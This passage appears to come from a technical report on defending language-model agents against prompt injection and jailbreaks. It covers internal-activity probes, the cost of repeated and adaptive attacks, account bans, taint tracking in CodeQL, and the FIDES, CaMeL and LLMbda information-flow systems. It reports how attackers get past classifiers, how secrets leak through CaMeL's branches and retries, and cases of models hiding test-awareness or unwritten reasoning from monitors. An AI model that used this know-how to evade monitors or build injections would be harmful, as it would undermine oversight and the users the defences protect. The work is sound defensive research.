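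Adding a layer can also do more harm than good. In Bhagwatkar and colleagues' AgentDojo test, adding the Minimizer to the Sanitizer reduced the attack success rate from 0.02% to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks completed fell by nine percentage points. The Sanitizer alone had already stopped nearly all of the fixed attacks, so the Minimizer could add little. It might have helped more against attacks that got past the Sanitizer. Those are the attacks that matter for a second layer, but the test couldn't measure how well the Minimizer stops them.

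### Monitors inside the model

A second filter helps most when it uses different information from the first, and the model's internal activity is a promising source. Cunningham and colleagues compared a probe that reads this activity with two external classifiers, using about 7,000 exchanges from human red-teamers whose work they kept out of the training data. With every system set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations, the probe missed about 1.4% of the attacks. That was fewer than the smaller classifier missed and slightly more than the larger one, which they built from Claude Haiku 4.5.

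Combining the probe with the larger classifier worked better than using either alone or combining the two external classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe and the larger classifier ranked the attacks less similarly than the two classifiers did. This suggests that the probe and the larger classifier make more independent errors, even though all three models were trained on largely the same data. The researchers chose the best weighting for each pair on the test set itself, which slightly inflates the results, but equal weights did nearly as well.

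The probe adds almost no computation because it uses numbers the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with four billion parameters would need about eight billion, or 21,000 times as many. However, the probe flagged more harmless scientific questions than the external classifiers did.

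Reading internal activity also addresses a weakness of small guardrails, which may interpret a text less accurately than the larger model they protect. A probe uses the larger model's interpretation. To evade the probe, an attacker has to get the model to produce the forbidden answer without the activity that normally accompanies such answers.

That may still be possible, because the attacker writes the text that causes the activity. A probe trained to detect outsiders' instructions could inherit the confusion between style and source that Ye and colleagues found. The comparison of probes and classifiers also used a fixed set of attacks, though the complete system, including the probe, then went through the 1,736 hours of human testing.

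More ambitious tools translate a model's internal activity into sentences. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together. One turns a list of internal numbers into a description, and the other is trained to reconstruct the numbers from the description alone. If the reconstruction is accurate, the description must carry much of the information in the original numbers.

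During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, this method revealed cases where the model believed it was being tested but didn't write this. The method's training rewards accurate reconstruction but doesn't directly reward true or readable descriptions, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. They were also looking for misbehaviour by the model itself, and a description that helps an investigator may not be reliable enough to block an email.

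Demand for such monitors is growing because the alternatives may become less effective. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so a monitor that reads only their output and written reasoning may catch less. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

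The *Technical primer* (2026) from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) says many monitoring techniques are new and researchers don't yet understand their limits well. Anthropic's products already include monitors based on translated internal activity, but Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

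## What does it cost an attacker to keep trying?

A guardrail that sometimes misses attacks can still be worth having if finding an attack it misses costs more than the attacker would gain. That cost depends on how many attempts the attacker needs, how much each attempt costs, and how often the attacker can reuse an attack that works.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and therefore fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, so that the result of one doesn't change the chances of the next, the probability that all *k* attempts fail is 1 − *p* multiplied by itself *k* times. In every other case, the attacker succeeds at least once:

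```
chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)^k
```

If each attempt has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%, so the attacker has about a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

| Success rate per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 65% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | over 99.9% |
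| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the first success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. If each attempt costs *c*, a success costs *c/p* on average. An attacker who only wants money will keep going as long as a success is worth more than that. At a success rate of 1% and a cost of ten cents per attempt, a success costs $10. A guardrail that lets through a tenth as many attacks raises this to $100, which would deter someone sending advertisements but not someone emptying a bank account.

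### Trying the same thing again

Real attempts aren't independent. Many classifiers give the same text the same score every time, so an attacker who resends a blocked email will usually get the same verdict. Rewording the email helps only if it changes the classifier's score or the agent's response.

Targets also differ. Suppose an attacker succeeds on 10% of attempts against one agent in ten and never succeeds against the other nine. The average success rate is 1%, but after 100 attempts on every agent, the attacker will have beaten only about 10% of them. If every attempt on every agent had an independent 1% chance of success, the figure would be about 63%.

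Published results show the same effect. The table compares measured success rates for prompt injection with the rates the formula predicts from the one-attempt rate. The figures for Claude Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for Claude Opus 4.6 come from VentureBeat. The other two rows come from system cards, the reports developers publish with new models. The GPT-5.6 Sol result is in Anthropic's July 2026 card for Claude Opus 5, and the last result is in its September card for Claude Fable 5.1.

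| Model | One attempt | More attempts | Prediction for independent attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% after 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 | almost 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% after 15 | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% after 15 | 1.5% |

Against Opus 4.5, the first ten attempts achieved almost as much as the formula predicts, but the next 90 achieved far less. Against Opus 4.6, eight independent attempts would have done as well as the 200 real ones. The Fable 5.1 rates are so low that rounding could explain the difference.

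These tests differ too much to rank the models. The last two rows use fixed attacks that the security company Gray Swan selected because they worked on many models, and nobody revised them for the model under test.

Fable 5.1 did much worse against Shade, Gray Swan's automated attacker. Gray Swan trained Shade on 40 coding scenarios using earlier Claude models, then gave it 200 attempts per scenario against Fable 5.1. The September card reports results for an older and a newer version of Shade, with and without probes, which are guardrails that inspect each tool result before the model acts on it.

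| Version of Shade | Probes | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older | off | 9.26% | 31 of 40 |
| Older | on | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Newer | off | 56.87% | 38 of 40 |
| Newer | on | 12.80% | 36 of 40 |

Against the newer version, the probes cut the share of successful attempts by more than three-quarters but fully protected only two more scenarios. An attacker with 200 attempts could still succeed in almost as many scenarios as before, so the per-attempt figures alone overstate how much the probes helped.

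Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because Shade had practised on the same scenarios and real attackers seldom get 200 attempts. A guardrail against a different kind of misuse also apparently made the attack easier. When Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier flags a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers in place of Fable 5.1. With the probes off, every success by the newer version of Shade came from a response by the older model, and none came from the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself.

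### Learning from failed attempts

An attacker who learns from failures can do better than the formula predicts. Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) measured this in *Adaptive Adversaries* with 21 simulated jobs, such as assessing a supplier or drafting replies to support tickets. In each job, an attacking language model controlled part of the defending model's input, such as a questionnaire answer or a ticket.

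The attacker had up to 15 attempts. After each failure, it received the defender's response and feedback from the scoring program, while the defender had no memory of earlier attempts. Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each played both roles across 945 contests.

| Attempts allowed | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 4.1% | 3.8% | 7.3% |
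| 10 | 7.3% | 6.7% | 13.0% |
| 15 | 7.9% | 9.5% | 16.8% |

Jain and colleagues' abstract for the ICML machine learning conference gives slightly higher rates after 15 attempts, ranging from 8.3% to 19.0%. In either version, a single-attempt test would have found almost nothing wrong with any of the three models.

Across all 945 contests, three first attempts (0.3%) succeeded. If every attempt had independently had that chance of success, attackers would have won about 5% of contests after 15 tries, but they won 11.4%. This comparison is rough because the first-attempt rate is based on only three successes.

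In a smaller experiment on three of the jobs, Jain and colleagues isolated the effect of feedback by comparing attackers that could see their earlier attempts and the defender's responses with attackers that couldn't. Both had 15 attempts per contest. The attackers with this history won 13 of 36 contests, and those without it won none. Two of the 13 wins are doubtful because the defender approved code that the attacker had already repaired, but the difference is still large without them.

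Attackers gain little by repeating fixed jailbreak templates, even at large scale. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) describes automated jailbreak attempts against Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8, covering 7,826 harmful requests. Fixed templates, such as ciphers and role-play, worked in at most 0.2% of roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Almost all the successes came from attacks in which a language model rewrote the prompt after each refusal.

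Those attacks usually succeeded within the first one or two rewrites, so extra rounds added little. But in Jain and colleagues' contests, the success rate was still rising after 15 attempts. How much another attempt helps therefore varies a good deal with the target and the task.

Using several attackers also helps, because they try different attacks. Against each defender, Jain and colleagues' three attacking models together found 1.7 to 2.2 times as many distinct successful inputs as the best one alone, though this took three times as many contests.

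### How long do experts need?

Britain's AISI measures the strength of safeguards by how long its own experts take to break them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart, and the harder one took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak. That figure is probably based on the times in *State of Jailbreaks* (2025) by Xander Davies, who leads AISI's team of attackers. They rose from ten minutes to seven hours over six months.

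The most recent public figure is from May 2026. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest version of ChatGPT. The time depends heavily on the developer and the topic, so this figure doesn't mean that safeguards got weaker after 2025. Davies reports five hours for help with biological weapons and ten minutes for other harmful content. Models whose weights anyone can download were 15 times easier to break than closed ones.

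A model's general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. Davies concludes that the gains came from developers' work on safeguards rather than from smarter models. The team still broke every system it tested.

Six hours is a long time for a curious teenager, but not for a criminal group or an intelligence service. The first person to find a jailbreak spends roughly that long, but if they share one that works on many questions, everyone else can use it in minutes until the developer blocks it. The same applies to the 30 hours that one bounty hunter spent on Anthropic's weapons classifiers.

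### What determines the price?

The cost of developing an attack is separate from the cost of using it. Suppose that developing it costs *F*, and that the attacker then tries it once on each of *N* targets. Each use costs *c* and succeeds with probability *q*, and each success is worth *V*:

```
expected profit = N × (q × V − c) − F
```

Most of the differences between attackers described in earlier sections affect *F*. Seeing a classifier's scores reduces *F*, and so does having a private copy of the classifier to test on.

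Language models have made *F* small. Jain and colleagues estimate that their 945 contests used about 110 million tokens, including the defenders' tokens. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists prices of $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. If every token were charged at the input price, the contests would cost about $880, or seven cents per attempt and $8 for each of the 108 successes. At the output price, each success would cost $41. The contests took an average of 6.6 minutes each, or about an hour of running time per success.

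Model prices are also falling. Anthropic charges less for Fable 5.2 than for Fable 5.1, although the newer model is more capable. If writing attacks cost a tenth as much as it does now, the $8 success would cost 80 cents. Defenders benefit too, since they can run larger classifiers or search for their own weaknesses for less money. As defences improve, the cost of beating the newest ones may fall more slowly.

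An attacker can reach more targets with one successful attack if it transfers well. Jain and colleagues replayed 62 successful input sequences unchanged. The replays succeeded 67% of the time against the model each sequence had originally beaten, and 12% of the time against the other two models. Sequences developed against GPT-5.4 beat Gemini in 26 of 36 trials, but those developed against Gemini beat GPT-5.4 in only six of 114.

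An attack that works on only one model can still be valuable if thousands of companies run their agents on that model. An attack can also outlast the model it was designed for. In browser tests for the September system card, Anthropic reused attacks developed against Claude Opus 4.7. With safeguards off, they succeeded in 2.64% of attempts against Fable 5.1, and at least once in ten of 110 environments. None succeeded when Anthropic added probes and a second classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls, but nobody had revised the attacks to get past these two classifiers.

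The effort an attack takes also depends on the attacker's goal. In a test of up to 64 attempts per task, Chen and colleagues separated attacks that only had to change the agent's answer from those that had to change something in an application. The success rates were 41% and 8%, respectively, against Claude Sonnet 5, and 81% and 29% against GPT-5.5. The difference was much smaller for some other models, such as DeepSeek V3.1, at 97% and 90%.

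### When is a higher price enough?

Spam shows how a small increase in cost can defeat an attack. For *Spamalytics* (2008), Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues infiltrated Storm, a network of hijacked computers that sent spam, to measure how much money the spam made. They changed the links in some of Storm's messages to point to a copy of an online pharmacy, which recorded attempted purchases without taking payment.

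Almost 350 million spam emails led to 28 attempted purchases worth about $2,732 in total, or less than $8 per million emails. Kanich and colleagues cite reports that spammers charged customers almost $80 per million, so an advertiser paying that price would have lost money. They suggest that the Storm botnet's owners were probably advertising for themselves, and that such thin margins make spammers vulnerable to new defences.

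The product *q* × *V* was so small that even a tiny rise in *c* could wipe out the profit. A filter that blocked nine-tenths of the remaining messages would make each delivered message cost ten times as much, no matter which messages it blocked.

Defenders can also make it harder for attackers to keep trying by targeting something other than the text. *Click Trajectories* (Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, 2011) traced three months of spam to the companies that supported the sales, such as website hosts and payment processors, and found that a handful of banks handled the payments for 95% of the drugs, counterfeit goods and software that the spam advertised. A spammer can reword a message or register another domain quickly, but finding another bank takes longer.

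An attacker can afford to spend much more per attempt when the target agent is valuable. If stolen bank statements are worth $10,000 to the attacker and each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the attacker can spend up to $100 per attempt. If an attempt costs seven cents, the defender would have to make attempts about 1,400 times as expensive, or successes about 1,400 times as rare, before the attack stopped being profitable.

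A thief who tricks an agent into transferring money needs an account to receive it, which a bank can freeze, but one who wants documents needs only an email address, and there may be no institution like a bank to intervene. Some attackers, such as governments and people with a grudge, don't need to make a profit.

Raising an attacker's costs works best against attacks that earn little per target, such as an injection that makes shopping agents recommend a particular product. It works less well when one success is worth thousands of dollars, unless defenders also reduce what a successful attacker can take.

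### Repairs that last and repairs that don't

A repair to a sanitizer can make an attack worthless. Once a developer corrects a flaw in an escaping function, *q* for that flaw falls to zero on every system that installs the update. The attacker loses the effort put into finding the flaw, and the developer doesn't have to make the same repair again.

Retraining a classifier also lowers *q* for the attacks in the new training data, as it did for the spam filters in Lowd and Meek's experiments. But it changes how the classifier scores other text too, and nobody can check every input for new misses. The attacker may need only a few more attempts to find one.

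Jain and colleagues showed that a defence can improve against one attack without improving against another. They added a paragraph to the defending models' instructions, telling them to distrust later additions that contradicted the original material. In one task, the model had to decide whether to accept a scientific paper, and the attacker inserted false reviewer scores. The new paragraph reduced the attacker's wins from 13 of 45 contests to none. In another task, the attacker tried to extract an earlier user's password and won 18 of 45 contests both before and after the change.

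With no wins in 45 contests, the true success rate could still be as high as about 8%, so even the drop to zero isn't a permanent fix the way a corrected escaping function is.

Replacing the model can also fix one weakness while making another worse. In a larger test with Opus 4.6 as the attacker, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted the paper in 47 of 60 contests and leaked the password in 12. As the target, Opus 4.6 never accepted the paper but leaked the password in 38. A company that switched from Gemini to Opus after an attack with false reviewer scores would have fixed that problem but made a password leak about three times as likely.

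A good score can also become outdated when attackers improve, even if the defence doesn't change, whereas a proof about an HTML encoder remains valid. In tests on the same 40 scenarios with probes off, the older version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Claude Opus 5, and the newer version succeeded in 90.93%. The difference came from longer training and a more diverse set of attacks.

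These examples involve whole models as well as classifiers, but in both cases a developer can stay ahead if finding and fixing each weakness takes fewer resources than the attacker needs to find the next one. Developers can run automated attacks before release to find weaknesses, but outsiders, who need only one weakness that the developer missed, can run them too.

### Limits, bans and planted text

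Defenders can make repeated attempts harder by limiting how many requests an account can make or closing accounts that set off too many alarms. These measures work because an attacker usually fails several times before succeeding, and some failures are easy to detect.

Suppose that each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 90% chance of setting off an alarm, and goes unnoticed but fails the remaining 9% of the time. If the service bans an account after three alarms, the chance of succeeding before the ban is:

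```
1 − (0.90 / 0.91)^3 = about 3.3%
```

Without the ban, 100 attempts would give the attacker a 63% chance of success. The ban doesn't change the guardrail's miss rate, but it means the attacker needs about 30 accounts to get the same chance. That is a serious obstacle if each account requires a verified identity and a minor one if accounts are free.

*Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) studied this idea with data from an online game. Players try to get a language model to reveal a password, and each level adds a different defence. In October and early November 2024, researchers at the security company Lakera randomly assigned players to different models, tasks and orders of defences. They collected 279,675 prompts from 15,448 players.

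The hardest level combined three defences: a search for forbidden words, a separate model that checked the conversation, and detailed instructions to the model holding the password. Depending on the task, between 2.9% and 6.4% of the players who tried this level beat it. They were skilled, since they had already beaten each defence separately.

Pfister and colleagues then looked at the attacks that none of the three defences had detected. They calculated that ending a player's session after the combined defence had flagged three prompts would have stopped 75% of these attacks, because the players had already had at least three prompts flagged before they sent the successful one.

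The drawback is that ordinary users set off alarms too. If a guardrail wrongly flags one harmless message in 1,000, a customer who sends 1,000 messages has about an 8% chance of at least three false alarms. Counting alarms only within one session or one day reduces this problem but lets a patient attacker wait for the count to reset. Pfister and colleagues also found a downside for users, but they measured it with 60 prompts written to look suspicious, so typical users would probably be affected less.

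A model's memory can have a similar effect. On three of Jain and colleagues' jobs, attackers won 57% of contests when the defender had no memory of earlier attempts and 31% when it did. But an attacker who can open a new conversation can erase that memory.

Gandalf's players typed directly to the model, so a session identified the attacker. When an attacker plants text in a web page, the session no longer identifies them, because the request comes from the victim's agent and the attacker may not have an account.

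| Measure | Attacker who uses the service directly | Attacker who plants text in a web page |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on requests | Slows the search | Limits the victim's requests |
| Ban after several alarms | Forces the attacker to get another account | Locks out the victim |
| Hidden scores | Make each failure less informative | Little effect, because the attacker wouldn't see them anyway |
| Comparing alarms across users | Can link accounts that send similar attacks | Can identify a dangerous page and block it for everyone |

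All four measures still have some effect if the attacker develops the text by testing it on an account with the same service, but they don't affect testing on a downloaded classifier or an agent the attacker runs privately.

Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know exactly how a target's agent is set up, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. These are good reasons to expect lower success rates against a particular company than in tests with 200 attempts. They are less reassuring for planted text, because one public page can compromise any agent that reads it, as the same system card notes. If 100,000 agents read a page and 0.1% follow its instructions, the attacker compromises about 100 agents with only one attempt against each.

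Comparing alarms across users is therefore the most useful of these measures against planted text. If a provider's guardrail flags a page for a few of its customers' agents, the provider can block the page for the rest, much as Gmail uses reports from some users to protect others. The attacker can then move the text to another page or show each visitor a different version. If the attacker tested the text on a copy of the guardrail until it no longer raised an alarm, there may be no alarms to compare.

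## How do taint-tracking systems for agents treat a guardrail?

A taint-tracking tool that traces untrusted text towards a language model can stop at a guardrail, as it would at a sanitizer, or ignore the guardrail and keep tracing. The developers of CodeQL, GitHub's analysis engine, faced this choice in 2026 and changed their decision as they worked.

### CodeQL and the guarded client

In April 2026, the developer BazookaMusic began adding prompt injection checks for JavaScript. The first version, *Add prompt injection detection (CWE-1427) for OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google GenAI SDKs* (2026), included an example program that copied a website visitor's text into an agent's instructions. In the example, this is marked "BAD" for an ordinary agent and "GOOD" for one built with OpenAI's guardrails library.

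By June, BazookaMusic (2026) was treating system prompts and user prompts separately in the draft *[Javascript] Prompt Injection queries*. A system prompt contains the developer's instructions to the model, while a user prompt contains the request or material the model should work on. The draft calls it a bad pattern to put a user's text in a system prompt even behind a guardrail, "because it's non-deterministic", so a guardrail doesn't clear taint there. For user prompts, the draft counts a client wrapped in OpenAI's library as a sanitizer, but acknowledges that the client might be misconfigured or that its guardrails might be irrelevant to a particular attack.

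Randomness can't justify this split, because a guardrail is just as random when it screens user prompts. Randomness also isn't the main problem, since a classifier that always gives the same text the same score can still miss an attack, and will then miss it every time.

CodeQL probably treats the guarded client as a sanitizer to give programmers a way to resolve alerts. User text is supposed to reach the user prompt, so a tool that reported every such path would raise an alert for almost every chatbot. But CodeQL then stops tracking the text completely, however well the guardrail works. The draft's sample guardrail gets a verdict from a language model, with a confidence threshold of 0.7. Changing that threshold would change which attacks get through but not what CodeQL reports.

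GitHub released only part of this work in July. The release notes, *CodeQL 2.26.0* (2026), list one new prompt injection query, which covers system prompts in JavaScript and TypeScript. They mention user prompts only as a category of sink and don't mention guarded clients. The query's help page, *System prompt injection*, recommends keeping user text out of system prompts or, if it has to go in, checking it against a fixed allowlist. In the page's example, a visitor chooses a persona for the chatbot, and the program accepts only "pirate", "teacher" or "poet". This check meets the condition for clearing taint, because the only words a visitor can add to the prompt are ones the developer chose.

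A Python version, *Prompt injection detection for python* (BazookaMusic, 2026), was under review in July. It still lists guarded clients as sanitizers, but its example of safe code no longer includes a guardrail. In a trial on public projects, the Python queries raised 86 alerts. Opus, an AI model, reviewed them and judged 84 correct, meaning that untrusted text reached a prompt, whether or not anyone could exploit it.

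In one of the other two alerts, the program restricted a name to lowercase letters, digits and underscores, or to a list of known names. The review treated the restriction as a real protection that CodeQL had failed to recognise. The list is a real protection, but the character restriction is weaker. It would stop SQL injection, which needs a space or a punctuation mark that the rule forbids. An instruction could still get through, though, because a language model can read words joined by underscores.

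### How taint passes through a model

CodeQL examines source code before the program runs, so it has to make one decision for all future inputs. Other systems label data while an agent is working and check the labels before each tool call. They need a rule for what happens to the labels when data passes through a language model.

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, extend the "or" rule from ordinary taint analysis to the model's whole context. Nobody can work out exactly which words influenced a model's output, so the output inherits the labels of everything the model had in front of it:

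```
label(output) = the most restrictive combination of the labels
                of all messages and tool descriptions in the context
```

This is safe but restrictive. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the overnight emails and then pay the usual electricity bill. Once the agent has read a stranger's email, the payment is tainted, even if all its details came from the user. Costa and colleagues mention a less restrictive method from earlier work. It looks for a smaller set of messages that leads to a similar response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone, so the new response needs to carry only their labels.

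The labels in this system record integrity and confidentiality. Integrity is whether the data is trusted or untrusted, as in ordinary taint analysis. Confidentiality is a list of people who may read the data. When a model combines documents, only people on every document's list may read the result. For example, if Ann, Ben and Carl may read one document and Ben, Carl and Dee may read another, only Ben and Carl may read a summary of both.

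Two rules use these labels:

- **Trusted action:** the agent may take a consequential action, such as a bank transfer, only if the decision to take it and the details of it come from trusted data.
- **Permitted readers:** the agent may send data only to people who are allowed to read it.

The second rule limits the damage from prompt injection but doesn't prevent it. An agent that follows an injected instruction still can't send a private file to a stranger. Neither rule depends on whether a text looks malicious.

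### FIDES

Costa and colleagues, who work at Microsoft, built these rules into a system called FIDES. It keeps untrusted text away from the planner, the model that chooses which tools to call. Suppose a user asks the agent to summarise the latest three emails and send the summary to a colleague:

1. The planner calls the tool that reads the mailbox.
2. FIDES labels the emails as untrusted. Showing them to the planner would taint its context, so FIDES stores them in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name.
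3. The planner asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise whatever is in the variable. FIDES stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
4. The planner calls the messaging tool, giving the colleague's address and the name of the summary variable.
5. FIDES checks the rules, replaces the name with the summary and sends the message.

The planner chose the tool and the recipient without reading the emails, so an injection in an email can't change either choice. It can still affect the summary, for example by causing the second model to return an empty one. A stricter rule could require the message text to be trusted as well, but then the agent couldn't send summaries of strangers' emails.

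The planner can open a variable and read its contents when a task requires it. Doing so taints the planner's context, and the trusted-action rule then blocks consequential actions.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, the simulated workplace used in several of the guardrail studies. The table compares FIDES with a basic agent that reads everything directly, both running on GPT-4o. The last column is a simple average across AgentDojo's four settings, measured without attacks.

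| System | Rules enforced? | Successful injections | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic agent | no | 152 | 84% |
| Basic agent | yes | 0 | 42% |
| FIDES | no | 21 | 61% |
| FIDES | yes | 0 | 50% |

The rules stopped the attacks in both systems. Hiding text in variables reduced successful injections even without the rules, but its main benefit was letting the agent complete more tasks with the rules on. Even so, FIDES completed only half of the tasks, compared with 84% for the unprotected agent.

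AgentDojo's own scoring counted three successful attacks against FIDES with the rules on. Costa and colleagues reported zeros because they reclassified all three after checking them by hand. In their view, AgentDojo sometimes counted as a success a tool call that the rules had blocked, an action that the rules allowed, or a change to some text that didn't alter the agent's actions. A zero therefore means that no attack broke the rules, but an attacker who only wants to distort a summary could still succeed.

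The FIDES evaluation also labeled a type of data as untrusted if at least one AgentDojo attack used it. This gives a clear baseline, but the labels therefore covered every place where the benchmark's attackers could write. A company has to decide which sources to trust without knowing where attackers can write, and if it wrongly labels a shared folder as trusted, FIDES won't stop an attack from that folder.

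The attack text was a fixed template. This was a serious weakness in tests of guardrails, but it matters less here because rewording an injection can change a classifier's score but not the label on the email. An adaptive attacker would have to look for a source with the wrong label or something harmful that the rules permit.

Some of the lost tasks were impossible for any system with these rules. Several banking tasks ask the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as scheduling a payment, which is what the rules are meant to prevent. About 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks depended on what the agent found in the data, compared with 5% of the office tasks. Other tasks failed because GPT-4o often confused the variables' names. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks, up from 41%.

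Guardrails can be just as disruptive. Two of the four that Nasr and colleagues tested on AgentDojo roughly halved the share of ordinary tasks completed. The two studies used different models and tasks, but detection doesn't always preserve more usefulness than the alternative.

Costa and colleagues discuss adding a guardrail to FIDES, which does not otherwise rely on one. A system could run a document through an off-the-shelf injection classifier and, if it passes, change its label from untrusted to trusted. They warn that relying on such detectors could weaken the guarantee too much. Once a document was relabeled, the trusted-action rule would let its author influence bank transfers, and the system's security would depend on the classifier's miss rate.

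### CaMeL and the leaks around it

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) also keeps the planner away from untrusted text. The main difference is that its planner writes a program. A critique, *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026), shows most clearly what this adds.

In CaMeL, a privileged model turns the user's request into code without reading any untrusted data. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values to the program but can't call tools. As the code runs, an interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the security rules before each sensitive tool call. For the overnight emails, the program might go through the mailbox, ask the quarantined model whether each email requests a meeting, and add an event if it does. A malicious email could cause the program to add an event but not to make a bank transfer, because the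 program contains no code for one.

The rules also reduce CaMeL's usefulness. Garby and colleagues report that turning on its policy checks halves the share of AgentDojo's banking tasks it completes.

They also describe two ways for secrets to leak out of CaMeL. One is the branch problem that makes ordinary taint analysis undertaint. Suppose a program sets a variable called *rich* to true, then changes it to false only if the user's bank balance is low. If the balance is high, the second step never runs, so CaMeL doesn't label *rich* as secret, even though its value now reveals something about the balance. If the program then sends an email only when *rich* is true, whoever receives it learns that the balance is high.

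The second leak comes from the code around the interpreter. When CaMeL blocks a program, ordinary Python code lets the agent try again, and nothing tracks what the block reveals. Whether a rule blocks an attempt can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one yes-or-no answer about it. An attacker who can cause repeated attempts could extract the whole secret one answer at a time.

Neither leak involves a classifier, and developers can trace each to a specific gap in the tracking. Still, CaMeL can fail if its tracking misses something that matters, just as HTML sanitizers failed when they parsed pages differently from browsers.

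### Endorsement in LLMbda

As an alternative, Garby and colleagues propose LLMbda, a small programming language for agents in which every value has a label and every step of the computation passes labels on. It lets programmers create separate conversations for untrusted data and discard them afterwards, rather than building in a split between two models.

They prove noninterference, which for integrity means that changing the untrusted inputs can't change the trusted results. Because models produce random outputs, the theorem guarantees that the probability of each trusted result stays the same whatever the attacker writes. It doesn't cover what someone could learn from whether the program finishes. The theorem holds for every program in the language, including agents that write and run their own code, and the proof assistant Lean has checked the proof.

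Strict noninterference would make an email agent useless, since the emails could never affect anything it did on trusted authority. LLMbda therefore has an *endorse* command that marks untrusted data as trusted. Using a guardrail as a sanitizer would look something like this, in the notation used earlier for the guarded agent:

```
if (score(email) < 0.7)  { agent_read(endorse(email)); }
```

This line doesn't do what the programmer probably wants. The guardrail computes its score from the email, so both the score and the yes-or-no decision based on it are untrusted. A branch's result depends on its condition as well as the code inside it, so if labels follow every dependency, the branch's output is untrusted again despite the endorsement.

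If untrusted data could decide when to clear a label, an attacker who found the right wording could remove the label and the protection it gives. For a guardrail's verdict to clear a label, the programmer also has to endorse that verdict, which means declaring that a yes or no computed from untrusted text may decide whether the system trusts that text.

Endorsing the verdict puts the decision to trust it in the code, where a reviewer can find it and ask what evidence supports it, though it doesn't make the classifier more accurate. A sanitizer entry for a guardrails library is harder to notice because it suppresses alerts in every project that uses the library.

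Garby and colleagues also prove that endorsement can weaken protection against untrusted instructions without weakening protection of secrets. If a program wrongly endorses an email, the agent may act on the stranger's instructions, but the rule about who may read the bank statements still keeps them secret.

The researchers built an agent in LLMbda and ran it on AgentDojo's banking tasks with tracking always on. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its policy checks off, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. The theorem doesn't guarantee that every attack will fail, because a program can endorse the wrong data or allow a harmful action. The researchers tested only the banking tasks, so it isn't clear how many tasks the agent could complete in other settings.

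Garby and colleagues dismiss classifiers as an arms race that "guarantees nothing". They are right that classifiers offer no guarantees, but they ignore how much harder a good classifier can make an attack. Their own language allows a classifier, provided that the programmer states explicitly what its verdict may be used to decide.

### Yes-or-no answers and short lists

A system can clear part of the taint by restricting what can come out of an email, without judging whether the email is malicious. In FIDES, the planner can send the second model a question about a hidden email and require the answer to be true or false, or one item from a fixed list. Software prevents the model from producing anything else.

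This is a true sanitizer for the form of the answer. Suppose the goal is to keep the planner from reading a stranger's instructions. The software can output only "true" or "false", whatever the email says, and neither word contains such an instruction. The condition for clearing taint therefore holds for every input, even if the attacker completely controls the second model. The rewriting filters described earlier can't guarantee this because they can output any text.

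The attacker can still influence which value comes out. FIDES records the type of each answer in its label, so a rule can accept a true-or-false answer from an untrusted email but reject free text. The reasoning is that a short answer carries little information. If the planner asks *k* questions, each with *n* possible answers, the most information that the attacker can pass on is:

```
k × log2(n) bits
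```

One true-or-false answer carries one bit, and one choice from a list of eight carries three. A hundred true-or-false answers carry 100 bits, enough to spell about 12 characters. A program that asked enough small questions and assembled the answers into text would undo the protection.

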